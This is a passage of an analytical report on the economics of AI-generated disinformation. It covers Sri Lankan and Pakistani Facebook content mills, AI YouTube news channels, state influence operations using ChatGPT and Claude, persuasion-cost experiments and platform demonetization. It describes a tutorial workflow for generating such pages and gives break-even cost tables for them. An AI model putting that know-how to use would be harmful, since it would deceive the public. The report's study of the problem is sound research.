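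Geeth Sooriyapura claims to have made $300,000 from Facebook pages, according to Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation*. He also shared his screen to show that one page had earned $1,400 in one month, about a third of Sri Lanka's average yearly income. At that rate, 18 pages would need a full year to earn $300,000. That is possible in a network of 89 pages, but his students ran some of them, and most had been created or repurposed only between April and September 2025.

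Sooriyapura sells courses on making money, so he has a reason to exaggerate. IBTimes UK's *The Rise of AI-Generated Hate* soon dropped the qualification from the $300,000 claim and reported the sum as money he had pocketed. The screen-share is better evidence, but a teacher would naturally choose a good month to show. Sooriyapura denied wrongdoing and told reporters that he only taught Facebook monetization.

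A man in Pakistan who had no course to advertise gave a similar figure. In an interview for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026), he said he earned about $1,500 a month from Britain Today, a page with 192,000 followers. He had paid other creators to teach him the business but said he taught his own students for free. Reporters tend to find pages that have already succeeded, so $1,400 or $1,500 is probably well above what an average page earns.

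The man who ran the page said AI had produced everything, including its name, although he also copied protest videos from X and TikTok. A tutorial he had used shows how to ask Google's Gemini for trending news, paste the summary into the video editor CapCut to turn it into a video, and make the thumbnail with ChatGPT. He told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that his poor English kept him from understanding the posts. The reporters doubted he could have missed the pictures, but he didn't need good English to run the page.

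Content mills can change subject with the news. After the war with Iran began, DeSmog's *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* (2026) identified 13 pages or groups that posted AI-generated content about British fuel production. Sri Lankans managed at least four of them. Facebook removed the pages, and similar ones appeared. One had featured in a tutorial by Sooriyapura, who denied running them.

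*Truth, a casualty in Meta’s content monetization program* (Docot, 2026) traces a page in the Philippines called PH News Now, created on 21 April 2026. By 5 May, the page had posted six clips, each uploaded twice, in which an AI-generated news anchor promised families up to 10,000 pesos per schoolchild. The clips drew more than 1.5 million views and sent parents to an online form, so the owner may have wanted personal data as well as payouts.

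Docot found at least five other pages that had active monetization status even though fact-checkers had repeatedly flagged them. Two had held that status since 2019. Active status shows that Meta can pay a page, but not how much it has paid. Euronews' *Banned but still paid* (2026) also covers weak enforcement against repeat offenders.

### AI news and hired presenters on YouTube

YouTube channels can reach far larger audiences. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network active since the summer of 2025. It automated scripts, narration, pictures and thumbnails, and at least one channel published leftover chatbot text in its video descriptions. Some channels had more than a million subscribers, while one had only 13 subscribers. When a channel costs almost nothing to run, an operator can start dozens and make money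 from the few that succeed.

Similar channels invent stories about the collapse of American states run by Democrats. *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom* (Stan, 2026) reports that one channel falsely claimed Walmart was closing hundreds of stores in California. California Governor Gavin Newsom's office told Semafor that it had worked with YouTube to identify more than 700 accounts since January, which YouTube then removed (*The AI news accounts hyping a blue state dystopia*).

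Some operators hire people to read the scripts. Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, investigated about a dozen channels on which "ghost creators" posed as independent commentators and attacked progressive politicians. Researchers at Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made videos, had connected the channels through repeated phrases, shared music and links between their websites. The scripts appeared to come at least partly from a language model. The channels had more than 45 million views, and their audience was mostly American men over 55.

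Tani linked the network to a company called Virelox, which had offered presenters $26 per video. Real presenters cost more than computer-generated ones but help a channel escape YouTube's AI labels. AI made the writing cheap, but the operator then had to pay someone to make it look human.

The presenters' politics depended on what drew viewers. One criticised Donald Trump until his videos stopped gaining views, then reappeared a few weeks later on another channel, attacking Democrats. Virelox denies any connection to the second channel. Another presenter called his videos "paid ads", but the company's founder, Caleb Chan, says it takes no money from campaigns or other political clients. If that is true, its income probably comes from YouTube's advertising.

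Tani estimates that a small company with this many viral videos could earn tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars a month. Tens of thousands is easier to believe. If advertisers paid $4 to $9 per thousand views, the range that the Global Disinformation Index uses for websites, the company's 55 per cent share for the 45 million views would be between $99,000 and $223,000. If those views accumulated over five months, it would have earned roughly $20,000 to $45,000 a month.

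Virelox says it has a team of more than 50. Split among 50 people, that income is only $400 to $900 each, so these channels may have made little profit unless the staff also worked on other projects or were paid very little. Chan had boasted online of billions of views a month, far more than these channels received, but he was advertising to clients at the time, so the boast is weak evidence of what he earned.

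YouTube closed 20 channels the day after the investigation appeared, as Tani and Massara reported in *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026). The Next Web noted that the company cited its rules on spam rather than falsehood. Chan had once written that he lost 95 per cent of his channels in one month, and his business had survived.

### The break-even for one AI-run page

The case evidence supports a rough estimate of one successful Facebook page's monthly income and costs. The income figure comes from Sooriyapura's screen-share, and the AI cost comes from the NATO centre's 2025 experiment, in which ten euros paid for hundreds of videos. The estimate values the owner's time at Sri Lanka's average income, as if running this page were a full-time job. The $50 for advertising is an assumption, because ISD found that 56 of the network's 89 pages had bought advertisements but did not find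 out how much they spent.

| Dollars per month | Amount |
|---|---|
| Platform payouts | 1,400 |
| AI images and videos | 12 |
| Advertising the page | 50 |
| Owner's time | 350 |
| Profit | 988 |

The page breaks even at $412 a month, so payouts would have to fall by 71 per cent before the owner would be better off in an average Sri Lankan job. An owner with no other work, who counts only the $62 in cash costs, would keep running the page until payouts had fallen by 96 per cent.

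AI makes this business possible. Making ten videos a day with a human presenter, at $26 a video, would cost $7,800 a month, more than five times the page's income.

Meta doesn't publish its rate per thousand views, so outsiders can't calculate how many views the page needs. The Global Disinformation Index's assumed rates make it possible to calculate this number for X and for a website with the same costs. The website figures are numbers of advertisements shown, not visits.

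| Source of income | Rate per thousand | Needed to cover cash costs of $62 | Needed to cover all costs of $412 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, low estimate | $0.025 | 2.5 million | 16.5 million |
| X, high estimate | $0.125 | 500,000 | 3.3 million |
| Website, low estimate | $4 | 15,500 | 103,000 |
| Website, high estimate | $9 | 6,900 | 46,000 |

The website is harder to profit from than it looks because it has to attract visitors. A visitor who sees four advertisements at the highest rate brings in 3.6 cents. The Doppelgänger campaign paid Meta about $2.75 per click, about 76 times as much. Even if a content mill could buy clicks for a tenth of that price, it would lose money on nearly every visitor. It needs a platform's recommendation system to send it readers for free, so a platform can hurt a mill by recommending it less, even if another company pays for the advertisements.

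Most new pages probably fail, and the successful ones have to cover the cost of the failures. Suppose an owner starts five pages, and after two months Meta admits one to its programme and the owner abandons the other four. Running five pages for two months costs $620 in cash and $700 in the owner's time. The successful page makes a profit of $988 a month, so it recovers this $1,320 in about 40 days.

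If Meta halves the payouts, the profit falls to $288 a month and the owner needs more than four and a half months to break even. If the page were taken down three months after the first payout, the owner would lose $456, compared with a gain of $1,644 at full payouts. A payout cut can therefore cause owners to lose money on pages that are taken down, even if it is too small to make a surviving page unprofitable.

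## Observed operations and experiments on how AI changes costs

AI-generated video has made political Facebook pages profitable for people who could never have paid a presenter. Brett Benson, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, has argued more broadly that cheap generation will transform every kind of influence operation, including those that clients and states pay for. He made the argument after the university obtained documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that monitors and manipulates social media. In Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025), he said people used to think that costs, scale and human labour limited the reach of propaganda, but GoLaxy showed that "those limits no longer apply". If Benson is right, operators who adopt AI should be able to cut staff, reach more people for the same money, or both.

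### A propaganda site before and after AI

The best field evidence comes from DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign*, collected a nearly complete record of its posts before the BBC and Clemson University exposed the site in December 2023. They analysed 22,889 articles from April to November of that year, or about 94 a day.

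Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied stories word for word from partisan sites, mainly The Gateway Pundit and RT, and changed little more than the outlet's name. From then on, they used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. Wack and colleagues could date the switch because the wording suddenly became original and some published articles included the model's notes about its instructions, such as a note that the article favoured Republicans and portrayed Democrats negatively.

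After switching to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier months before the drop as their baseline, which makes the estimate more cautious. They can't rule out the effect of other changes at the same time, such as new staff. The drop is unexplained and suggests that the operators may have been reorganising.

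The articles also covered more subjects. Wack and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is higher when an article spreads across several topics instead of concentrating on one. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of 55 per cent. This average measures how much a typical article mixes topics, not how varied the whole site was, but the wider choice of sources suggests that the site's coverage also became more varied. The operators also had the model score stories for importance, which is part of an editor's job.

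Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The older articles were plagiarised from working partisan writers, so the model's articles were about as persuasive as professional work.

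Nobody outside the operation knows what DC Weekly cost to run. AI mainly let the operators use stories that had been in the wrong language or had the wrong slant. It did not replace a newsroom, because copying and pasting stories was already almost free.

The study doesn't measure how many people read the extra articles, which probably served mostly as a backdrop for the invented stories. The operation used the site to launder more than a dozen of these. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated one claiming that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. The wider network spread its stories through social media and through outlets in West Africa, Turkey, India and Egypt. Publishing more rewritten Fox News articles would not have replaced that network.

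An older Russian operation suggests that writing may be only a small part of the work. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that the Internet Research Agency, at its height, had a team of 400 people producing almost 1,000 items a week. Five full-time writers could have produced that many even at five posts an hour, the slowest rate in Musser's cost model. Either the count misses most of the agency's output, such as replies to other users, or most of the staff spent their time on something other than writing.

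### What AI companies found on their own models

By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including scams and hacking groups as well as influence operations, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). An AI company can read what operators ask its model to do, so its reports show which tasks they automate. But it learns little about their budgets, and it can report only the operators it catches.

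The early cases suggested that AI did not solve the hardest problem for influence operations, which is distribution. Ben Nimmo, who investigates these operations for OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped operators produce more content and translate it better but did not help them distribute it. None of the operations that OpenAI had disrupted by then relied on AI-generated content alone.

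In 2025, Anthropic disclosed a commercial operator that had automated more of the work. According to Candid.Technology, the operator ran more than 100 personas that interacted with thousands of real accounts and promoted clients' political views on Europe, Iran, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The operator used Anthropic's model, Claude, to write the content and to decide when each persona would comment, like or share, decisions that would otherwise have taken up an account manager's working day.

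OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another commercial case. The operators, who probably worked for a private Chinese firm that serves provincial governments, asked ChatGPT for code to automate log-ins and interactions across platforms. They also generated comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity.

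State operators also use AI for planning and paperwork. In a case OpenAI disclosed in February 2026, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). ChatGPT refused, but the user also had it edit status reports on other covert operations. OpenAI described the wider effort as "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained", so access to AI had evidently not made it small or cheap. DiResta adds that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used it to mass-produce articles.

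Better production has not reliably brought an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. OpenAI considered the operation's infrastructure more elaborate than that of the Russia-linked operations it had disrupted before. Typical social media posts still attracted few views, although some Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers, according to Bitdefender.

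The clearest staff cut in these disclosures comes from surveillance. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that a religious affairs intelligence office in China went from "many teams of analysts" to a single office that uses an AI assistant for thousands of investigations a month. An influence operation could save similar labour when studying its targets. But it also needs strangers to read and believe what it publishes, while surveillance doesn't need its targets to cooperate.

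### The front organisation that still needed staff

In October 2026, OpenAI published its first cases of influence operations it considered high-impact, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. OpenAI rates impact from 1 to 6, and few operations score above 2. It gave a Russian operation in Latin America a 5 and an Iranian operation a 4, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*.

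The Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank whose leader, Mia Clark, was an AI-created persona. They discussed wage scales, hiring and firing in reports they wrote with ChatGPT, so OpenAI concluded that they controlled the center. The local employees apparently did not know they worked for Russians. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that these employees, not a model, seem to have produced much of the center's published research.

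The Russians used ChatGPT mostly to report to their superiors, and fake material was a minority of the work, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They paid local people for research that a model could have written for almost nothing. One likely reason is that the researchers also interviewed experts, who would presumably rather talk to a local researcher than to an unknown account.

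The operation's widest-reaching success involved very little content. By their own account, the operatives impersonated an educational authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. The operators also released a fake, AI-generated audio clip of a water company employee warning that the company was about to cut off La Paz's water, which led the Bolivian government to issue a denial.

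A high impact score doesn't prove that an operation persuaded anyone, because a denial or a fact-check shows only that someone took a story seriously enough to answer it. The operatives also claimed credit for events they had not caused, as the Social Design Agency and other Russian contractors had done in their reports. But the Peruvian event and the Bolivian denial both happened, and there is less evidence of impact for most disclosed operations.

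The Iranian operation resembled a commercial firm working for a client, although OpenAI could not identify it. Its operators invented seven journalists and used AI to pitch and polish articles about the war between the United States and Iran. About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets carried almost 100 of these articles, and the Middle East Monitor published at least 21 of them. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University and co-wrote the DC Weekly study, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have found it much harder to write convincingly enough for such outlets.

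This is the best evidence that AI can lower the cost of distribution as well as writing. The Russian network known as the Company paid up to $600 to place an article in Benin, and 100 placements at that price would cost $60,000. OpenAI reported no payments by the Iranian operators. However, their articles often drew few comments or reactions, and at least one outlet, Daily Kos, let a persona post in a community section that anyone can join. The savings are smaller than $60,000 if paid placements would have brought in more readers.

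OpenAI also compared the campaigns that the operators described in their reports. Those that placed false stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

### Firms that sell AI-run personas

GoLaxy is the best-documented company offering to automate the personas themselves. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes synthetic personas, built partly with DeepSeek's open model, that can adapt their messages to an audience and mimic real people. The Record portrayed the system as already operational.

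Ohlberg is more sceptical in *Outsourcing Influence* (2026), a report for the German Marshall Fund. She notes that the fake accounts in GoLaxy's files were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. Across the Chinese industry, fully autonomous systems are still mostly in testing, and most products depend on human operators. One company's "smart" commenting system mainly monitors staff, simplifies their tasks and evaluates their performance.

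These companies have a large home market. In 2016, the central government made public bodies at every level responsible for responding quickly to online criticism, and thousands of them now buy monitoring services from competing vendors. To post comments on Chinese platforms, the authorities can call on government employees and a network of 20 million part-time volunteers, so AI may save them little in wages. Few staff have good enough language skills for operations abroad, so a model that writes fluent English or Spanish is worth much more there.

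But operating abroad has also become harder. According to Ohlberg, detection by Western platforms pushed GoLaxy from bulk automation towards personas that each behave like an individual user, which takes more effort per account. The company struggled to create personas on Facebook and was short of money. Neither Ohlberg nor the press reports give a price for a persona, so we can't tell whether GoLaxy's product is cheaper than a person running the same accounts.

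The NATO centre's 2025 test shows that publishing posts can be automated, but Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues did not test whether real people would follow the AI-generated character in the posts. About two months into the wider experiment, Bluesky had removed all the accounts the team had opened for posting, and X had removed two of the four opened there. An operator who automates posting would therefore still have to pay to replace accounts, and fake accounts cost more than in 2024 on every platform the centre tested in both years.

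### The cost of persuading one person

Experiments can at least estimate what it costs to change someone's mind, which field observations can't show. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two survey experiments with 10,417 people. Some participants talked with a chatbot about a political issue, some watched a video of a person arguing for the same position, and the rest were in a control group. The chatbot and the video were about equally persuasive. On college fees for undocumented immigrants, both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher a month later.

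Those participants had agreed to take part. In a real campaign, an advertiser can show a video to people who never asked for it, but people have to choose to talk to a chatbot. Chen and colleagues therefore bought ads on Meta that invited people to talk to their chatbot, and recorded what each conversation cost. They also estimated the cost of recruiting people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys.

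| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

Nearly all of the $3.68 went on getting someone to start the conversation, and only about 5 cents went on running the model. If AI were free, the cost per person persuaded would fall from $74 to $73.

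Chatbots look cheaper than advertising here because Chen and colleagues assumed that a real YouTube advertisement would have 1 per cent of the effect it had in their survey, but that a real chatbot conversation would have its full effect. They had asked 12 experts to estimate the figure for advertising, and 1 per cent was the lowest answer. The median was 14 per cent, which would cut the cost of persuasion by advertising to about $7. Even at 2.1 per cent, advertising would be as cheap as the cheapest chatbot.

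Chen and colleagues chose the low figure because advertising often has minimal effects in practice and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. They acknowledge that their chatbot figure may be too generous. They also used an election-season advertising price of $50 per thousand views, while Google's data suggest $2.70 to $8.10. However, the lasting effect came from a three-minute video, and a 30-second advertisement might have less effect. Their data don't establish that chatbots are cheaper than advertising.

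Recruiting a large audience is also difficult. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would change about 57,000 opinions. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to change about 5,500 opinions. People can also change their opinion on a policy without changing their vote.

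Newer models are more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. Conversations with the four models in the first experiment raised support on the same immigration question by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a short human video. If the lasting effect also grew by half, the cost per person persuaded through unpaid Meta conversations would fall by about $25, from $74 to $49, while free AI would save only $1.

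The 2026 study measured opinions immediately after the conversation, so nobody yet knows whether the advantage lasts. The chatbots also had more time than the video, which lasted 30 to 60 seconds, and typically wrote 614 words. Holding someone's attention through a conversation of that length is the expensive part for an operator.

### Which costs have fallen

The next table shows which way each cost has moved since operators began using generative AI. Only the entries for video and for buying accounts are based on recorded prices. The others are inferred from what operators did. "Unchanged" means there is no good evidence of a general fall.

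| Cost | Change | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Fallen | DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day (Wack and colleagues) |
| Translation | Fallen | Chinese firms depend less on scarce language staff (Ohlberg) |
| Video | Fallen | €10 pays for hundreds of videos (Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues) |
| Buying accounts | Risen | Prices rose on every platform tested in both 2024 and 2025 (Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues) |
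| Running accounts | Fallen | A model decided when more than 100 personas would act (Candid.Technology) |
| Distribution | Unchanged | Russian operators still ran a front organisation with paid staff (Johnson) |
| Audience attention | Unchanged | Recruitment took $3.63 of a $3.68 conversation (Chen and colleagues) |
| Management | Fallen for reports, unchanged for hiring | Operators used ChatGPT to update their superiors (NPR) but still managed staff (Johnson) |

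The entry for running accounts is the least certain, because GoLaxy's experience suggests that detection can add back some of the work that AI removes. The entry for distribution is also uncertain, because if more operators place articles as easily as the Iranian one did, that cost will have fallen too, at least for small outlets.

### Is attention now the scarce input?

Nimmo's argument about distribution leads to the view that attention, not content, now limits influence operations. People have only so many hours to read, and AI also helps everyone else competing for those hours. If every operator doubles its output while the audience stays the same size, the average post gets half as many readers, and operators then need cheap text to keep up.

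The main reply is that AI agents also replace the people who run accounts, which could save far more than cheaper writing does. Leaked Venezuelan documents described one person running 23 accounts, so 1,000 accounts would need about 44 people. At the $890 a month that Doppelgänger's translators earned, they would cost about $39,000 a month. Maintaining 1,000 blank accounts on X costs about €230 a year. The wage estimate combines figures from two countries, and these workers would spend some of their time writing. Still, if one person could supervise 1,000 accounts with an agent's help, the savings would be very large.

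Agents may also help operations get attention. Cyabra, a company that sells tools for detecting fake accounts, compared older and newer fake profiles for the NATO centre. The older ones mostly posted on their own pages and promoted one another. The newer ones use AI to write fitting comments under posts by journalists and influencers, who already have an audience. Cyabra also analysed 3,622 profiles discussing the entry of Russian drones into Polish airspace in September 2025, and classified 22 per cent of them as fake. It's unclear how many people read the fake profiles' comments, and only a few comments can appear near the top of a popular thread.

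The network of AI-generated YouTube channels already has nearly two billion views, but a content mill like this can drop any subject that people don't want to watch and try another. A firm hired to damage Ukraine's reputation in Bolivia has to keep promoting that message even if nobody clicks. Cheap generation has therefore changed the content mill's business more than the hired firm's. Even once writing and managing accounts cost almost nothing, the hired firm will probably still have to pay to reach an audience.

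## Before-and-after evidence on cutting off advertising and platform payouts

A successful AI-run Facebook page can lose about 71 per cent of its payouts before its owner would earn more in an average Sri Lankan job. Companies that promise to cut off deceptive publishers seldom take away that much of their income. Researchers have checked these promises mainly by comparing public lists of approved publishers from different dates, which show who could earn money but almost never how much.

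### The European Union's 2022 Code of Practice

In June 2022 Google, Microsoft and other companies signed the European Union's voluntary Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation. Their first commitment was to keep advertising money away from publishers of disinformation. *Before & After* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the advertising networks then left such sites.

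The researchers started with 2,469 websites that fact-checkers or earlier researchers had rated as unreliable, and used two public files to find out who sold each site's advertising space. A website's ads.txt file lists the networks that may sell its space, with an account number for each. A network's sellers.json file lists the accounts the network has approved. A site can list a respectable network it has no contract with, so they counted a relationship only if the same account number appeared in both files. They also excluded resellers' accounts.

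The comparison covered 461 sites in December 2021 and January 2024. By January 2024, Google had dropped 51 per cent of the sites it had worked with before the Code, Lijit 43 per cent and Amazon 37 per cent. The other six of the nine biggest networks had each dropped at most 5.4 per cent.

Almost all the sites Google dropped had few visitors. It had stopped working with 96 per cent of the sites in the bottom fifth by traffic, but with hardly any of the most popular ones. Amazon and Microsoft worked with more of the popular sites than they had two years earlier.

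Papadogiannakis and colleagues classed 88 sites as popular, with more than about 290,000 visits a month, and 351 as unpopular. As a hypothetical example, suppose unpopular sites averaged 50,000 visits a month and popular ones 3 million. An ad network that dropped every unpopular site would drop 80 per cent of the sites, but these would account for only 6 per cent of the visits.

The study has no control group of reliable sites. Papadogiannakis and colleagues say they didn't need one because they wanted to know whether the advertising had gone, whatever the reason. That is fair for the popular sites, which kept their advertising. But without small, reliable sites for comparison, we can't tell whether Google was dropping sites for publishing falsehoods or dropping small publishers in general.

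The sample also leaves out any site that shut down or deleted its ads.txt file before 2024. If losing Google's money forced some sites to close, the study misses the cases where demonetization worked best. The traffic figures date from January 2024, so some sites may have been small because they had already lost their income. The researchers found no significant change in the group's overall popularity between 2021 and 2023, but the sites Google dropped could have shrunk while the others grew.

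Contracts on file might also be dormant, so the researchers sent automated browsers, posing as men and women in three countries, to the sites that were still active. They found advertisements on 392 sites, and Google had served some on 272 of them.

The site What Really Happened had confirmed accounts with 196 networks. Losing any one of them would probably make little difference, which is the substitution problem that economic models predict.

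Papadogiannakis and colleagues also report that Google worked with almost as large a share of the least reliable news sites as of the most reliable ones. Science Feedback's European audit found a wide gap, with 48 per cent of unreliable sites against 79 per cent of reliable ones. The results may differ because Papadogiannakis and colleagues could only examine sites with an ads.txt file, which had already started selling advertising, and many unreliable sites never do.

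### Facebook pages that lost their payouts and got them back

Before-and-after evidence on platform payouts comes mainly from What To Fix's *Demonetizing Repeat Disinformers* (2026). What To Fix, a non-profit that campaigns on how platforms pay publishers, worked with Raskrinkavanje, a Bosnian fact-checking organisation that rates posts for Meta. They selected 290 Facebook pages that Raskrinkavanje had fact-checked at least ten times between 2020 and 2025. What To Fix then looked for the pages in its archive of Meta's lists of publishers in its payment programmes.

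Meta had admitted 51 of the pages (18 per cent) to at least one programme at some point. Nobody knows how many of the other 82 per cent applied, so we can't tell whether Meta's screening kept them out. Nine of the pages were later invited to the newer Content Monetization programme, including the page with the most fact-checks, which had left 424 of its 464 uncorrected.

What To Fix found no consistent relationship between the number of "false" ratings a page received and the restrictions Meta imposed. Some pages received as many as 30 such ratings during one contract. In some cases, Meta seems to have barred a page from one programme but not another. Of the accounts that Meta demonetized, 84 per cent later returned to the lists. More than half of the restrictions ended within a month, and some lasted two days. Several accounts returned while their "false" ratings still stood.

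The 84 per cent comes from a small group. What To Fix doesn't give the number of demonetized accounts, but it can't be more than 51 or fewer than 19, the smallest group that could produce the figure (16 out of 19). All the ratings came from one fact-checker in one country. Meta may have removed some ratings under its expiry rules, and a two-day gap could be a mistake in a list rather than a suspension. Meta did not answer What To Fix's questions, so these explanations haven't been ruled out.

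A page can still be well worth running after a one-month suspension. Suppose the Sri Lankan page that earned $1,400 in a month earned that much every month, or $16,800 a year. A one-month suspension would cost its owner $1,400, or 8.3 per cent of the year's income, and a two-day suspension would cost about $92. With costs of $412 a month, the one-month suspension would reduce the year's profit from $11,856 to $10,456.

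Most pages earn far less. According to EMARKETER's *Meta monetization checks keep flowing to pages that break its rules*, Meta paid nearly $3 billion to about 16.2 million accounts in 2025. That averages roughly $185 per account, so a month's suspension would cost the average account about $15.

The penalty is even smaller when divided among the offences. If Meta suspends the page earning $1,400 a month for one month after 30 false ratings, each rating costs the owner about $47. If fact-checkers rate only one in ten false posts, the cost per false post falls to about $4.70. An owner whose false posts each earn $5 more than harmless ones would still make more money by publishing them.

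What To Fix has found a similar pattern among sanctioned publishers. According to its report *Bankrolling Sanctioned Entities*, Meta cut off pages belonging to the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, but Sputnik pages were back on Meta's lists from October of that year. Being listed doesn't prove that Meta paid a page. In June 2025 Meta took four more pages off the lists, including an RT page for Egypt, after What To Fix identified them. Meta's spokesperson said the company acts against accounts that appear to be run by or for sanctioned parties. A year later, accounts linked to sanctioned pro-Russian figures still seemed to have access to Meta's payment tools, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Accounts linked to EU-sanctioned pro-Russian influence actors*.

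### The Macedonian sites after 2016

Some publishers have lost so much income that they stopped. Lead Stories' *From Macedonia With Facts* (2025) quotes an account of how the town of Veles in Macedonia became famous in 2016 for more than 100 websites that published fake stories supporting Donald Trump. The sites made their money from advertising and got most of their readers from Facebook pages. Local investors hired students to copy articles from right-wing American websites, work that a language model would do now.

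In 2017 Facebook removed more than 30 of these pages within two months, and BuzzFeed News' *Macedonian Publishers Are Panicking After Facebook Killed Their US Political Pages* describes the alarm in the town. Two years after the election many of the sites had disappeared, according to Oman Observer's *How a Macedonian town became a ‘fake news’ hub?*

Facebook mostly took away the Veles sites' readers, which reduced their advertising income. Google also closed advertising accounts, though it refused to tell CNN how many. Meanwhile, the election had ended, and with it some of the demand for stories about Hillary Clinton. Nobody recorded the sites' income month by month, so we can't tell how much each change reduced it, and Veles doesn't prove that demonetization works.

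The trade also survived the first crackdown. Lead Stories' *Decline and Fall of a Macedonian Fake News Network* documents a network that kept operating openly, using Facebook and Google services. The companies' countermeasures had not caught it, although its falling numbers suggest that Facebook's changes were hurting it. Losing readers may likewise cost the owners of today's AI-run pages more than a short suspension of payouts would.

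### X changes who gets paid

In January 2026 X revoked access to its data for apps that paid users in cryptocurrency for posting. The largest schemes, known as "InfoFi", used the data to score people's posts and rewarded those who drew the most attention to a crypto project. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, blamed the apps for a "tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam", according to The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies to ban InfoFi* (2026).

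Kaito, one of these companies, closed its rewards scheme the same day, and its token lost 14.5 per cent of its value within hours. The ban affected a community of 157,000 users rewarded for posting, according to Coinspeaker's *X Bans InfoFi Apps as Kaito Sunsets Yaps, Pivots to Creator Platform* (2026).

Kaito's founder, Yu Hu, said spam had largely persisted through a year of trying stricter eligibility rules and higher thresholds, partly because rival schemes had looser rules or none. X's ban applied to all the schemes at once, so posters couldn't switch to a laxer one on X. Posters could still move to other platforms, and Bier mockingly offered to help the schemes' developers move their business to Threads and Bluesky.

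The payments stopped, but it is harder to say whether the spam did, because X has published no count from before and after. Interest in cryptocurrency was already fading, and The Defiant's *It's Not Just Crypto Twitter That's Dead* cites falling mentions across social media. A drop in crypto posts after January could come from the end of the payments or from the loss of interest.

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, X also announced that anyone who posted an AI-generated video of armed conflict without saying so would lose their share of revenue for 90 days, and permanently after a second offence. The videos can stay up, as 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage* (2026) explains. For a poster with steady earnings, 90 days is a quarter of the year's income. But as Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators*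 (2026) points out, the rule applies only to people in the revenue-sharing programme and only to war videos, so an AI-generated video of a riot would still earn money.

In April X cut payouts to "aggregators", accounts that repost other people's material. Bier said X had reduced their payouts to 60 per cent and would take off another 20 per cent in the next cycle, according to Social Media Today. That would leave them with 40 per cent of their original payouts if the second cut is a percentage of the original amount, or 48 per cent if it is a percentage of the reduced amount. TechRepublic's *X Cuts Clickbait Payouts and Exposes a Creator Program Problem* (2026) objects that X is now punishing behaviour its own payments encouraged. If so, that is a reason to expect the cuts to work, since people who responded to the money should also respond when it shrinks.

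Meta has a comparable policy against unoriginal content. It shows copied posts to fewer people and may demonetize accounts that mostly copy. Meta's *Rewarding Original Creators on Facebook* (2026) presents the policy as a success and reports that views of original Reels, Meta's short videos, roughly doubled in the second half of 2025, according to MediaPost's *Meta Defines 'Original' Content, Tests Protection Tools*. Meta changed the ranking and the payments together, so the increase is weak evidence for the effect of demonetization alone. A content mill that generates a new video for every story may also pass as original, which would give AI users an advantage over those who only copy.

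### Advertisers leave made-for-advertising sites

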